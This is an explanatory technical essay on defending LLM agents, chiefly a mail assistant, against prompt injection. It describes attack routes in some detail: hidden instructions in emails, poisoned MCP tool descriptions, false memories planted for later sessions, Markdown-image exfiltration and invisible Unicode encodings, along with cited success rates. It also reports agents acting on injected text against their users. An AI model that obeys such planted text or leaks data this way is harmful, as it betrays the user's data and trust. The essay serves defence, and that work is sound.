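# Validating inputs and filtering outputs at trust boundaries in LLM applications

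## Trust boundaries, and why a language model is not one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation. Developers build applications around these models, such as customer-service chats, coding tools and email assistants. In these applications, ordinary code collects text from several places, passes it to the model, and then uses the output, for example by displaying it or running a search. Some of the collected text comes from strangers, and the security problem is how much they can make the application do just by choosing what to write.

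Security engineers start such problems by looking for trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A typical example is the boundary between a public website and the company database behind it. Anyone can type into the website, but only the company's own code should issue commands to the database. A program is vulnerable if it acts on input from across that boundary without checking it, even if no visitor has sent anything malicious so far.

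### A form field and a database

The classic failure at this boundary is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that writes security guidance for developers, gives the example of a form field for a customer's name. The code looks up the account balance by adding whatever the visitor types to the end of an unfinished query. If the visitor types a name followed by a condition that is true for every row in the table, the condition becomes part of the query and the database returns every customer's balance.

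The fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes the whole query in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name separately. The code is already fixed when the database receives the name, so the database treats the name only as data. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database looks for a customer whose name is that exact string. This holds for every input, so the developer never has to recognise an attack.

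Placeholders cannot stand in for table names, column names or the sort order, which have to be part of the query itself. For these, OWASP recommends validation, which means accepting data only if it meets a stated rule about form, range or origin. Here the rule is an allow-list, meaning the code holds a list of permitted table names and refuses everything else. Escaping instead lets the data through but rewrites it so that the receiving program treats it as data, for instance by marking each quotation mark as an ordinary character. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping for SQL, because the rules vary between databases and escaping is not guaranteed to stop every injection. Validation is not sufficient either, because valid data can still break a query that the code builds by joining strings. A surname field, for example, has to accept the apostrophe in O'Brien, which is also the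 character that ends a string in SQL.

LLM applications add an output filter, a check outside the model that can block or alter the model's output before it reaches anyone. The web form has no model, but code that blocked any page showing more than one customer's balance would do the same job. Such a check only has to recognize output that should never be released, regardless of how the attack got in.

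### One sequence of tokens

A user asks a mail assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that a program runs in a loop and allows to call tools. It can read the user's inbox, search the web, keep a memory between sessions, send mail in the user's name, and show its answers as formatted text.

To answer, the application gathers the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, some notes from memory and the emails that the mail tool fetched. In the application's code these are separate objects, each labelled with its role, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which it operates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template converts the list of messages into this sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each message begins and whose it is, but the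 chat "is still just a sequence of tokens." The control tokens have only the meaning that the model learned in training. Two chat models derived from the same base model use different control tokens, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the token that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue writing the user's message.

OpenAI (2025) published the full format for its gpt-oss models and illustrated it with a weather query. The finished sequence contains a system message, the developer's instructions with tool descriptions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call to the weather service, and the service's reply, labeled with the tool's name. In the mail assistant, an email that anyone might have written would take the place of that reply. According to OpenAI, when instructions conflict, the model ranks system messages first, followed by developer,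 user, assistant, and tool output.

That ranking is learned behaviour, and no code enforces it when the model processes the email. OpenAI likewise says that describing an output format in the developer message will influence the model, but that a developer who wants a guarantee has to use code to constrain the model's choice of tokens with a grammar.

An application can stop attackers from forging control tokens by encoding any look-alike text as ordinary characters. This is worth doing, and it is the closest thing to escaping that the token sequence allows, but it doesn't control how much weight the model gives the real control tokens when the text between them reads like an order. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this uniform handling of sources that deserve very different levels of trust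 as the structural cause of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads rather than from the user.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection clearly resembles SQL injection, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison does harm. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the case against it in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article begins with a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. So far this is the same problem as in the form field, with data running as an instruction.

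SQL injection can be fixed because a database already treats instructions and data differently. The engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, so a parameterised query only has to keep the two apart. In a language model, David C argues, there is only the next token. Detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and marking data as data all try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. His worry is partly historical, because SQL injection was known in the 1990s and still peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Security staff who expect an equivalent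 of the parameterised query for prompts may build as carelessly as the web developers did.

He proposes an older comparison in place of the SQL one. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

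Each piece of code had done what its author intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's authority, which came from both the customer and the operators. The compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has its own privileges and is induced to use them by someone with fewer. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would supply a capability for the output file but could not supply one for the billing file, so the compiler would not confuse the customer's authority with the operators'.

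The mail assistant is in the compiler's position. It has the user's authority to read everything and send mail, and it takes in text from the user and from anyone who knows the address. Hardy could repair the compiler because its code can specify, at each write, whose permission it is using. When a model produces a request to send mail, nothing in the request reliably records which sentence in the model's input prompted it. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that an injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to put the limits in ordinary code around the model, where capabilities still work.

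His premise doesn't quite support his conclusion, though. The predictions of a model that only predicts tokens can still depend on the role markers, and to some extent they do. The premise shows that any such dependence is learned, but how well a model can learn it is an empirical question.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by authority, an approach they called the "instruction hierarchy", and the idea has since become standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, describes a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction has an authority level. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) observes that if this training worked perfectly, text in a retrieved document would never override even a bland system prompt.

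Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule a precise form. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the system message to tool output. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

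Each role narrows the choice left by the roles above it, and an instruction that would leave no acceptable response drops out.

Read literally, the rule has a gap that matters for email. Suppose the user asks for a summary, and an email contains a request to send a copy of the inbox to some address. A response can do both, so the intersection is not empty, and the rule allows the email's request unless the system prompt, the developer or the user has forbidden it. A stricter policy, under which the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it, closes the gap in theory.

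Training then has to make the model follow the policy. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicting low-priority messages written by an attacking model. They graded its replies with short Python programs and rewarded those that kept to the higher-priority instruction. On a fixed set of known prompt-injection attacks, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. When 127 paid testers attacked, refining their messages as they went, they succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Having a second copy of the model check each reply for violations lowered the figure to 7.1%.

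The tasks were things like keeping a PIN secret, and a stranger sending email usually gets less feedback than those testers had, so the 11.7% does not carry over directly to a mail assistant. Still, the perfect score on the fixed set was no guarantee. Training makes the right response more likely on the attacks it samples and, with luck, on similar ones, but it doesn't guarantee that response for any input. A parameterised query is safe whatever the visitor types because of how the database reads it, whereas a trained model is safe against a given message only if it happens to respond well, and any message can be rephrased in endless ways.

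Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the way a text sounds affects a model's internal representation of its role more than the role marker does. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then wrapped real user messages in the markers for tool output. Across four models, the probes still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%, and that of "tool" never passed 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

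Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognizing familiar attack patterns, not by tracking where text came from. That may be too strong, because Guo and colleagues' model also improved against kinds of attack it had not been trained on. Ye and colleagues did not probe that model; the ones they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. But even if some models do track where text came from, they separate instructions from data only to a degree, and whoever writes the email can influence that separation.

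### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking by how the attack works. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety rules built into the model, while prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) reprints his definitions. Willison objected that people often use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave, when most of what they mean is jailbreaking.

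For a mail assistant, the practical difference between a jailbreak and an indirect injection is who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the provider's rules, perhaps to get instructions for something dangerous. In an indirect injection, a third party attacks the user, who has only asked for a summary. The categories overlap, since a user can also type an injection straight into an application to extract its hidden prompt, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats both as failures to respect higher-priority instructions. The distinction still matters for defence because a filter can look for dangerous content in a jailbreak, while an injection can be an ordinary request, such as "Forward the latest contract to this address", that is an attack only because the user didn't write it.

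### What one email might be after

An attacker can reach the mail assistant with only the user's email address and no password. One message in the inbox puts the attacker's words into the model's input sequence the next time the user asks about the mail.

The attacker's most obvious target is private data. The assistant can search years of correspondence, and sending any of it to an outsider is exfiltration, whether it leaves in a message or less visibly, through a formatted answer or web request. The attacker might also want to send messages from the user's account, because a request for payment is more persuasive when it comes from a colleague's real address. Or the attacker might plant a false note in the assistant's memory, such as a changed bank account for a regular supplier, which would still be there weeks after the user had deleted the email.

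Criminals have begun putting prompt injections in phishing emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, carried fake invoices for about $88,000, a forged reply chain and a 10% discount about to expire. They also contained text that was hidden from people but readable by a mail-reading agent. This kind of fraud can work even if the assistant sends nothing, because the controller may pay an invoice that the assistant's summary presents as routine.

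## What an agent reads and writes, and which crossings need a check

Email is only one way a stranger's words can reach the mail assistant. The model's context is everything the program gives it at one step of its loop, and the program adds the result of each tool call to the context for the next step.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far researchers usually trust them. The system prompt and the user's prompt count as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Document collections fall in between because most papers trust them but some describe attacks through them. This ordering is a reasonable start, but even the user's message is less safe than its trusted status implies.

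### What comes in

Most assistants accept links that open a new conversation with the prompt already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, with an added instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. The count covers attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. Because the instruction arrives as user input, a model trained to give users priority over tool output will give it the same priority as the user's own instructions.

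Software can also imitate the user's click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's mail.

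An attacker who uses email can choose the victim. In one demonstration that Notebookcheck covered in August 2026, one prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox were enough to make Claude in Chrome act against its user. The attackers copied the Gmail contents, shared the user's whole Google Drive with themselves and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, even in a mode where the assistant asks before acting. A calendar invitation did similar damage in Perplexity's Comet browser.

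Checking the sender offers only limited protection. Mailbox interfaces typically give an agent the "From" line without the raw authentication data behind it (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*). Even a message that passes every authentication test can come from a compromised account, or contain a stranger's text that a colleague forwarded.

Someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for the assistant to find it, but doesn't need to own the site, because they can post the text in a comment. Planting text in a shared document collection works similarly, except that the assistant can retrieve the passage every time a query matches it. Files and images can also carry text that the model reads but a person does not see.

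Tool results can do harm without containing any instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice with the attacker's bank account on it. The agent carries out the steps the user wanted but pays the attacker. A detector that looks for commands would miss this, because the account number is well-formed data in the correct field.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to a model. The server describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model uses that description to determine when and how to call the tool. Whoever maintains the server can therefore add text to the model's context before the tool has returned anything.

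Microsoft's incident-response team worked through an attack of this kind in guidance that TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* dates to 30 June 2026. A finance department adds a third-party server to its invoice agent to validate bank details, and someone approves it. Later, an update changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description instructs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each validation request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary to the server, which returns a plausible answer.

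The finance department is illustrative, but Microsoft writes that attackers used the technique in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. It advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and to review every change. An application can enforce part of this with ordinary code by storing the exact description a reviewer approved and refusing to load any other.

A message from another agent can carry content from anything that agent has read. If a research agent summarises a web page for the mail assistant, the page's author can get text into the assistant's context, and that text arrives as a message from another agent in the same system.

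| Input | Who can write to it | What an attacker gains | Check it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, pages with pre-filled links, software that imitates a click | The user's rank in the model's ordering | Show pre-filled text and wait for a real action by the user |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | Text that returns whenever a query matches | Restrict who can add documents; label each passage with its source |
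| Web pages | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | A hearing whenever a search finds the page | Label as untrusted; limit what the agent can do afterwards |
| Mail and invitations | Anyone who knows the address | Delivery to a chosen victim | The same, plus sender authentication where a rule depends on the sender |
| Files and images | Whoever made or last edited them | Text that people don't see | Checks on type, size and format; label as untrusted |
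| Tool results | The tool's operator and anyone who feeds it data | Instructions, or false values in a valid format | Checks on form and range; a source label |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, at any update | Standing instructions wherever the tool is available | Approve the exact text and refuse changed versions |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier session | Influence that outlasts the original message | Keep the source label; confirm what goes in |
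| Other agents' messages | Anyone who can write to those agents' inputs | The credibility of a known component | Authenticate the sender; pass source labels along |

### What goes out

Model output goes to a sink, which is any place that receives it and does something with it. The same output can be harmless in one sink and dangerous in another. For example, a web address does nothing in a plain-text file, but a browser that loads it as an image sends a network request.

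| Output | Where it goes | What can go wrong | Check it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed text | Browser or mail program | Remote images, misleading links, false statements | Escape it, or remove formatting that loads anything |
| Tool arguments | Mail, calendar or payment service | A wrong recipient, file or amount | Allow-list of values, or the user's approval of the exact values |
| Generated code | Shell or interpreter | Commands that run with the assistant's permissions | Isolation from files and networks the task doesn't need |
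| Database writes | Database | Altered queries, false records | Parameterised queries; validation of each field |
| Memory writes | The context of later sessions | A false fact or standing order | Source label; the user's confirmation |
| Messages to other agents | Another model's context | An injection that spreads | Source labels that travel with the message |
| Network requests | An outside server | Private data inside an address | Allow-list of destinations |
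| Logs | Log viewers, reviewers, other agents | Active content and secrets in a place nobody guards | Plain-text display; removal of secrets before storage |

Checking seven of these rows does not make the eighth safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, makes the general point by applying the old principle of complete mediation to agents. Under this principle, a trusted component must check every request that crosses the boundary against the policy, and no request may bypass the check.

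Developers often leave a path unchecked. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined agents that load skills, which are installable packages that teach an agent a task, and verified 104 vulnerabilities. Eight of the agents had configurable approval settings that should have covered 89 of the vulnerabilities, but 31 of those 89 remained exploitable. Either the agent reached an operation by a path that bypassed the approval policy, or the policy didn't list the operation.

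The security firm PromptArmor found such a path in a developer tool. Its *OpenAI API Logs* describes a test application, built on OpenAI's programming interface, that helps a bank verify its customers. The application combined a customer's private details with material from web sources, one of which contained an injection. The injection made the model write an image in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and included the customer's data. A browser that tried to load the image would have sent the data to that server.

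A second model classified the answer as malicious, so the application blocked it and flagged the conversation. A developer investigating the flag would open the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which also rendered Markdown. The viewer would load the image and send the customer's passport and financial details to the attacker.

Replacing the judge with a better filter inside the application would not have helped. PromptArmor notes that the leak also threatened applications that stripped images from answers or displayed only plain text, because the log kept the original. A user who saw an oddly empty answer might give it a thumbs-down, which could lead a developer to open the original in the log, where nothing blocked the image. The application's filtering could therefore make developers more likely to view the malicious answers. Several of OpenAI's preview tools for developers rendered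 images in the same unsafe way.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through OpenAI's bug-bounty contractor, which closed the report as not applicable. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published its account. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was under way. The mail assistant's inventory of sinks has to include the support team's dashboard, the error tracker, and any program that later uses another model to summarise the logs.

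### The least trusted text in the context

An application cannot check every sentence its model reads for bad intent, but it can track where each sentence came from. It treats output as only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in the context that produced it, because no one can reliably tell from outside the model which sentence prompted a given output.

The rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and follows them through a program. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies it to agents, uses two integrity labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted, ordered so that $T \sqsubseteq U$. Combining two labels with the join operation $\sqcup$ gives $U$ if either of them is $U$. If a model computes an output $y$ from texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

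$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell(x_n),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the label. One untrusted email among a hundred trusted notes makes the output untrusted. The label concerns origin and not truth: a stranger's email may be perfectly accurate.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) calls this a "low watermark" policy, because a running computation's trust level falls to that of the least trusted source it has read and does not rise again. In its example, a program fetches a page from a dubious site, which adds the site's name to the program's label. When the program then tries to write to a place that requires the user's own level of trust, the system stops it with an error.

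In *Flowsh*, a sensitive action is allowed only if the context in which the model requested it and all the relevant arguments are labelled $T$. An attacker could use an untrusted context to choose the action, or an untrusted argument to choose the recipient. So once the mail assistant has read even one message from a stranger, it can't send anything on its own authority for the rest of that session.

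Labels can also track secrecy. Each output gets the label of the most confidential text in the context, which helps catch accidental leaks as well as attacks. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) mentions an agent that loaded passwords while debugging and later put them in an outgoing email, and a case where one user's private budget appeared in an answer to someone else.

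*Agent libOS* (2026) never drops a label merely because the model appears not to have used part of its context. As a result, a newsletter the model seems to have ignored still blocks a harmless note to the user's sister. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) accepts that this strict rule is sound but may be too conservative. It describes an alternative in which the system works out which messages influenced the answer, then has the model write it again with only those in view. The second answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without seeing the other messages, though an attacker who can influence the selection could still do some harm.

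Girrens and Wang measured how strict checking affects SPA, an agent that checks labels before it acts. The attack they tested never succeeded on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks with planted injections. But turning on the label checks cut the agent's baseline task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that passed outside data to a sensitive action, such as paying an invoice or answering an enquiry. Applying the rule to every action makes the assistant much less useful, so it matters which actions are checked strictly.

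### Memory turns output into input

Memory is where applications most often lose the label. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as two steps. In one session the user supplies an input $U$, which may include a document, and the system updates its store $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}).$$

In a later session, with a new input $U'$, the model answers

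$$y = G\big(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big).$$

Here $W$ writes memories, $R$ retrieves the relevant ones and $G$ generates the answer. (This $U$ is an input, not the untrusted label.) The attacker's document appears only in $U$. By the second session, only a short note remains, and it looks like something the assistant knows about its user. Under the working rule, the note should keep the label of everything in the context that produced it. If the application stores the text without the label, it turns untrusted output into trusted input.

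In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The second request is genuine and the context on Tuesday contains no suspicious email, but the account number is still the attacker's. SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label on retrieval, so the number's origin is still available to the check on Tuesday.

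*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a version of the attack that needs only a plausible lie. An email falsely says a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to write to that colleague, and the email goes to the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliably one email can plant such a memory. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback from the victim's agent. Beforehand, the researchers trained a model to write the emails, using a copy of a typical agent for practice. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this to the user, and acted on it in a later session. On 56 test cases with the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, 87.5% of attacks succeeded when the agent checked mail on a schedule in the background and 75.0% when the user had asked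 it to check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks on these two models all failed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the vulnerability.

When the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the improvement came from the user being able to notice. This supports showing memory writes to the user rather than relying on the model to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues recommend source tags on memories, confirmation of sensitive writes and a log of changes.

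Models differ widely in how often they store false memories planted in documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used one reusable attack template in many documents, and GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 cases aimed at the agent's actions. Both models are now several months old. The difference between them is a reason to put the check in code, where it still applies if the model changes.

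According to Kayssel's *MCP Security*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in May 2026 how to plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory that then sent data out in every later session. The attack left deferred instructions during a harmless exchange and triggered them later, which got past safeguards that inspect only the current context. Microsoft has patched the flaw. In a similar earlier attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a document with injected instructions wrote to memory, and an invisible image sent each later conversation to the attacker.

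### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

With nine kinds of input and eight of output, a developer needs a way to decide where to focus. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed looking at combinations. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can then write an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. If any one of the three conditions is missing, this theft fails.

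Willison's evidence is a list of products on which researchers demonstrated the attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. The injections presumably still worked on the model but could no longer send data out. Willison adds that no vendor can make such fixes for users who combine tools themselves, and a single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could open private code repositories, publish changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone can file.

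Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until research finds a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent must not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

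Meta's worked example gives an email assistant three ways to comply. It can read mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes [A]. It can run without access to anything sensitive, which removes [B]. The third way is to send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C].

Property [C] is broader than Willison's third element because it includes any change of state, such as deleting a file. But the rule still permits [A] and [C] together. Willison objected to this in *New prompt injection papers* because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta has a partial answer, since [B] also covers sensitive systems, and an agent that can do serious damage arguably has access to one. But the developer then has to decide which systems are sensitive before anything has gone wrong.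 The simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) had no private data, yet its agents read one another's messages and had tools for committing crimes against one another.

A larger gap is that the Rule of Two applies only within a single session. Suppose the mail assistant reads strangers' mail in a morning session and saves a few notes, with no access to the archive. That session has [A] and [C]. In the afternoon, a new session has the archive and the send tool but no new mail, so it has [B] and [C]. Both sessions follow the rule, but a poisoned note still carries the attacker's instruction from the first to the second. The same thing happens between two agents when one reads the web and the other holds the private data. The Rule of Two works across sessions and agents only if stored notes and incoming messages count as untrustworthy input whenever they came from untrustworthy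 sources, as the working rule requires.

### Which crossings matter most for the mail assistant

The mail assistant has all three properties. Reading mail only from trusted senders would protect it from most strangers, but new customers and suppliers are strangers too, and their mail is what users most want help with. Without the archive, it couldn't answer questions about past correspondence. So the most important checks are on [C], at the send tool, the displayed answer, web requests and memory writes. Developers are most likely to think of the send tool, but an answer that loads a remote image or a search query that contains a line from a contract also sends data out.

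For outgoing mail, the simplest check is an allow-list of recipients, with the user's approval required for anyone else. The list also needs protection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classes an email client's contacts and drafts as trusted, because the client manages them, and message bodies and attachments as untrusted. That holds as long as the user maintains the contacts. If the assistant can save an address it found in an email, or write a draft after reading one, the contacts and drafts can contain untrusted text and need labels like those on the memory.

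Approval also works only if the user sees what they are approving. A button that reads "Send reply?" doesn't show that the recipient has changed. The user should see the full address and the final text, and the program should send exactly what was on the screen. Meta warns that people click through such prompts, which is a reason to keep them rare.

Even a perfect allow-list permits harm inside the organisation. A message asking the accounts department to pay a new supplier goes to a trusted recipient and contains nothing secret. An agent can also do harm by deleting messages or accepting invitations, neither of which discloses anything. A developer who guards only against data theft would leave many harmful actions possible. Among the 104 flaws reported in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, 49 let an attacker inject commands and 22 let an attacker modify files, while 27 disclosed files and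 five made network requests.

None of these checks stops a user from paying a fake invoice that the assistant's summary presents as routine. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser outcomes that its rule does not prevent, but it may be serious for a financial controller. The useful check here is on the displayed text. The program can take the sender's real address and the account number directly from the message, show them beside the summary, and compare the account number with the one on file for that supplier.

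## Format checks on incoming content

An email reaches the mail assistant as bytes, which ordinary code must convert to text before the model can read it. That code is a good place for deterministic checks, which always give the same result on the same data. Their order matters. The program first limits size and file type, then decodes the content to one canonical form, normalises the Unicode characters, removes invisible ones, and reduces HTML to the text a person would see. Finally, it parses the result against a schema that describes the accepted fields and values.

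The program should check size first because every later step takes time and memory. A compressed attachment of a few kilobytes can expand to gigabytes, so the program has to apply the size limit again while unpacking it. It should then check the file type against an allow-list, using the file's opening bytes and not just its name, which the sender chose. An assistant that summarises invoices, for example, may need to accept only PDF files and a few image formats.

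### Decode first, then check

A developer might try to keep links to a known fraudulent site out of the model's context by searching each raw message for the site's name. But mail programs often encode message bodies in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The site's name does not appear in the encoded body, so the message passes the check. The mail library then decodes the body, and the link enters the model's context.

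MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that a program that validates input before decoding it cannot detect data that becomes invalid only after decoding. GCVE's *CWE-180*, which covers the same weakness, adds that a program should not decode the same input twice. In a web address, for example, %2e stands for a full stop and %25 for the percent sign, so an attacker can write a full stop as %252e. One round of decoding gives %2e, which passes a check for full stops, and a second round in a later component produces the full stop. This matters for file names because two full stops in a path mean "the folder above". OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, from a foundation for open-source security, gives the example of a path that leaves its folder in this way to reach a password file.

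Deleting characters after the check causes the same problem. *CWE-181* (2006) shows a script that checks a new directory name for a forbidden sequence and then deletes every tilde. If the forbidden sequence is two full stops, a name with a tilde between them passes, and the deletion creates the sequence. An invisible character in the middle of a word can hide the word from a check in the same way, so the program has to remove such characters before it runs any checks.

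### Characters that people don't see

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows several ways of writing the same thing. The letter é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts these variants to one form. The mild version, NFC, merges only true equivalents like these. A stronger version, NFKC, also converts full-width letters and ligatures to ordinary ones, which is useful for comparing identifiers but turns 10² into 102. NFKC is therefore better for comparisons, and NFC for text the model will read. Neither converts a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles, so a forged address can still look right to a person. An exact allow-list still rejects it because the characters don't match.

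Some characters are invisible on screen. The Tags block of Unicode duplicates the printable ASCII characters in a range that almost no font displays. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, meant to adjust the look of the preceding character, and *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tokenizers keep them. No list of invisible characters is complete for every program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tried 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It kept 130 as invisible, but warned that some might show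 up in other browsers or editors.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models obey instructions written in invisible characters. Five models answered trivia questions that contained a hidden request for a different answer. Without tools or any hint about the encoding, the models gave only the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python but no hint, they did so in 0 to 11% of cases. When they had the tool and the system prompt explained the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

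The models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current. Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode, because an attacker who controls only a document can't write to the system prompt. But an email can explain an encoding in its own visible text. A model should give that explanation less weight than a system prompt, so the risk from a stranger's email probably lies between the two sets of figures.

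Removing every zero-width character would damage legitimate text, because Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner to shape letters and many emoji use it to combine symbols. Graves recommends removing all Tags block characters but only suspicious sequences of zero-width characters. Length is a useful clue, since in one of the test's encodings a twelve-character instruction took up 96 zero-width characters in a row. Removing the Tags block also does minor damage, because the flag emoji for Scotland and Wales use it and turn into plain black flags without it. After removing these characters, the program should normalise the text again, in case an invisible character had separated a letter from its accent.

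### What the reader would have seen

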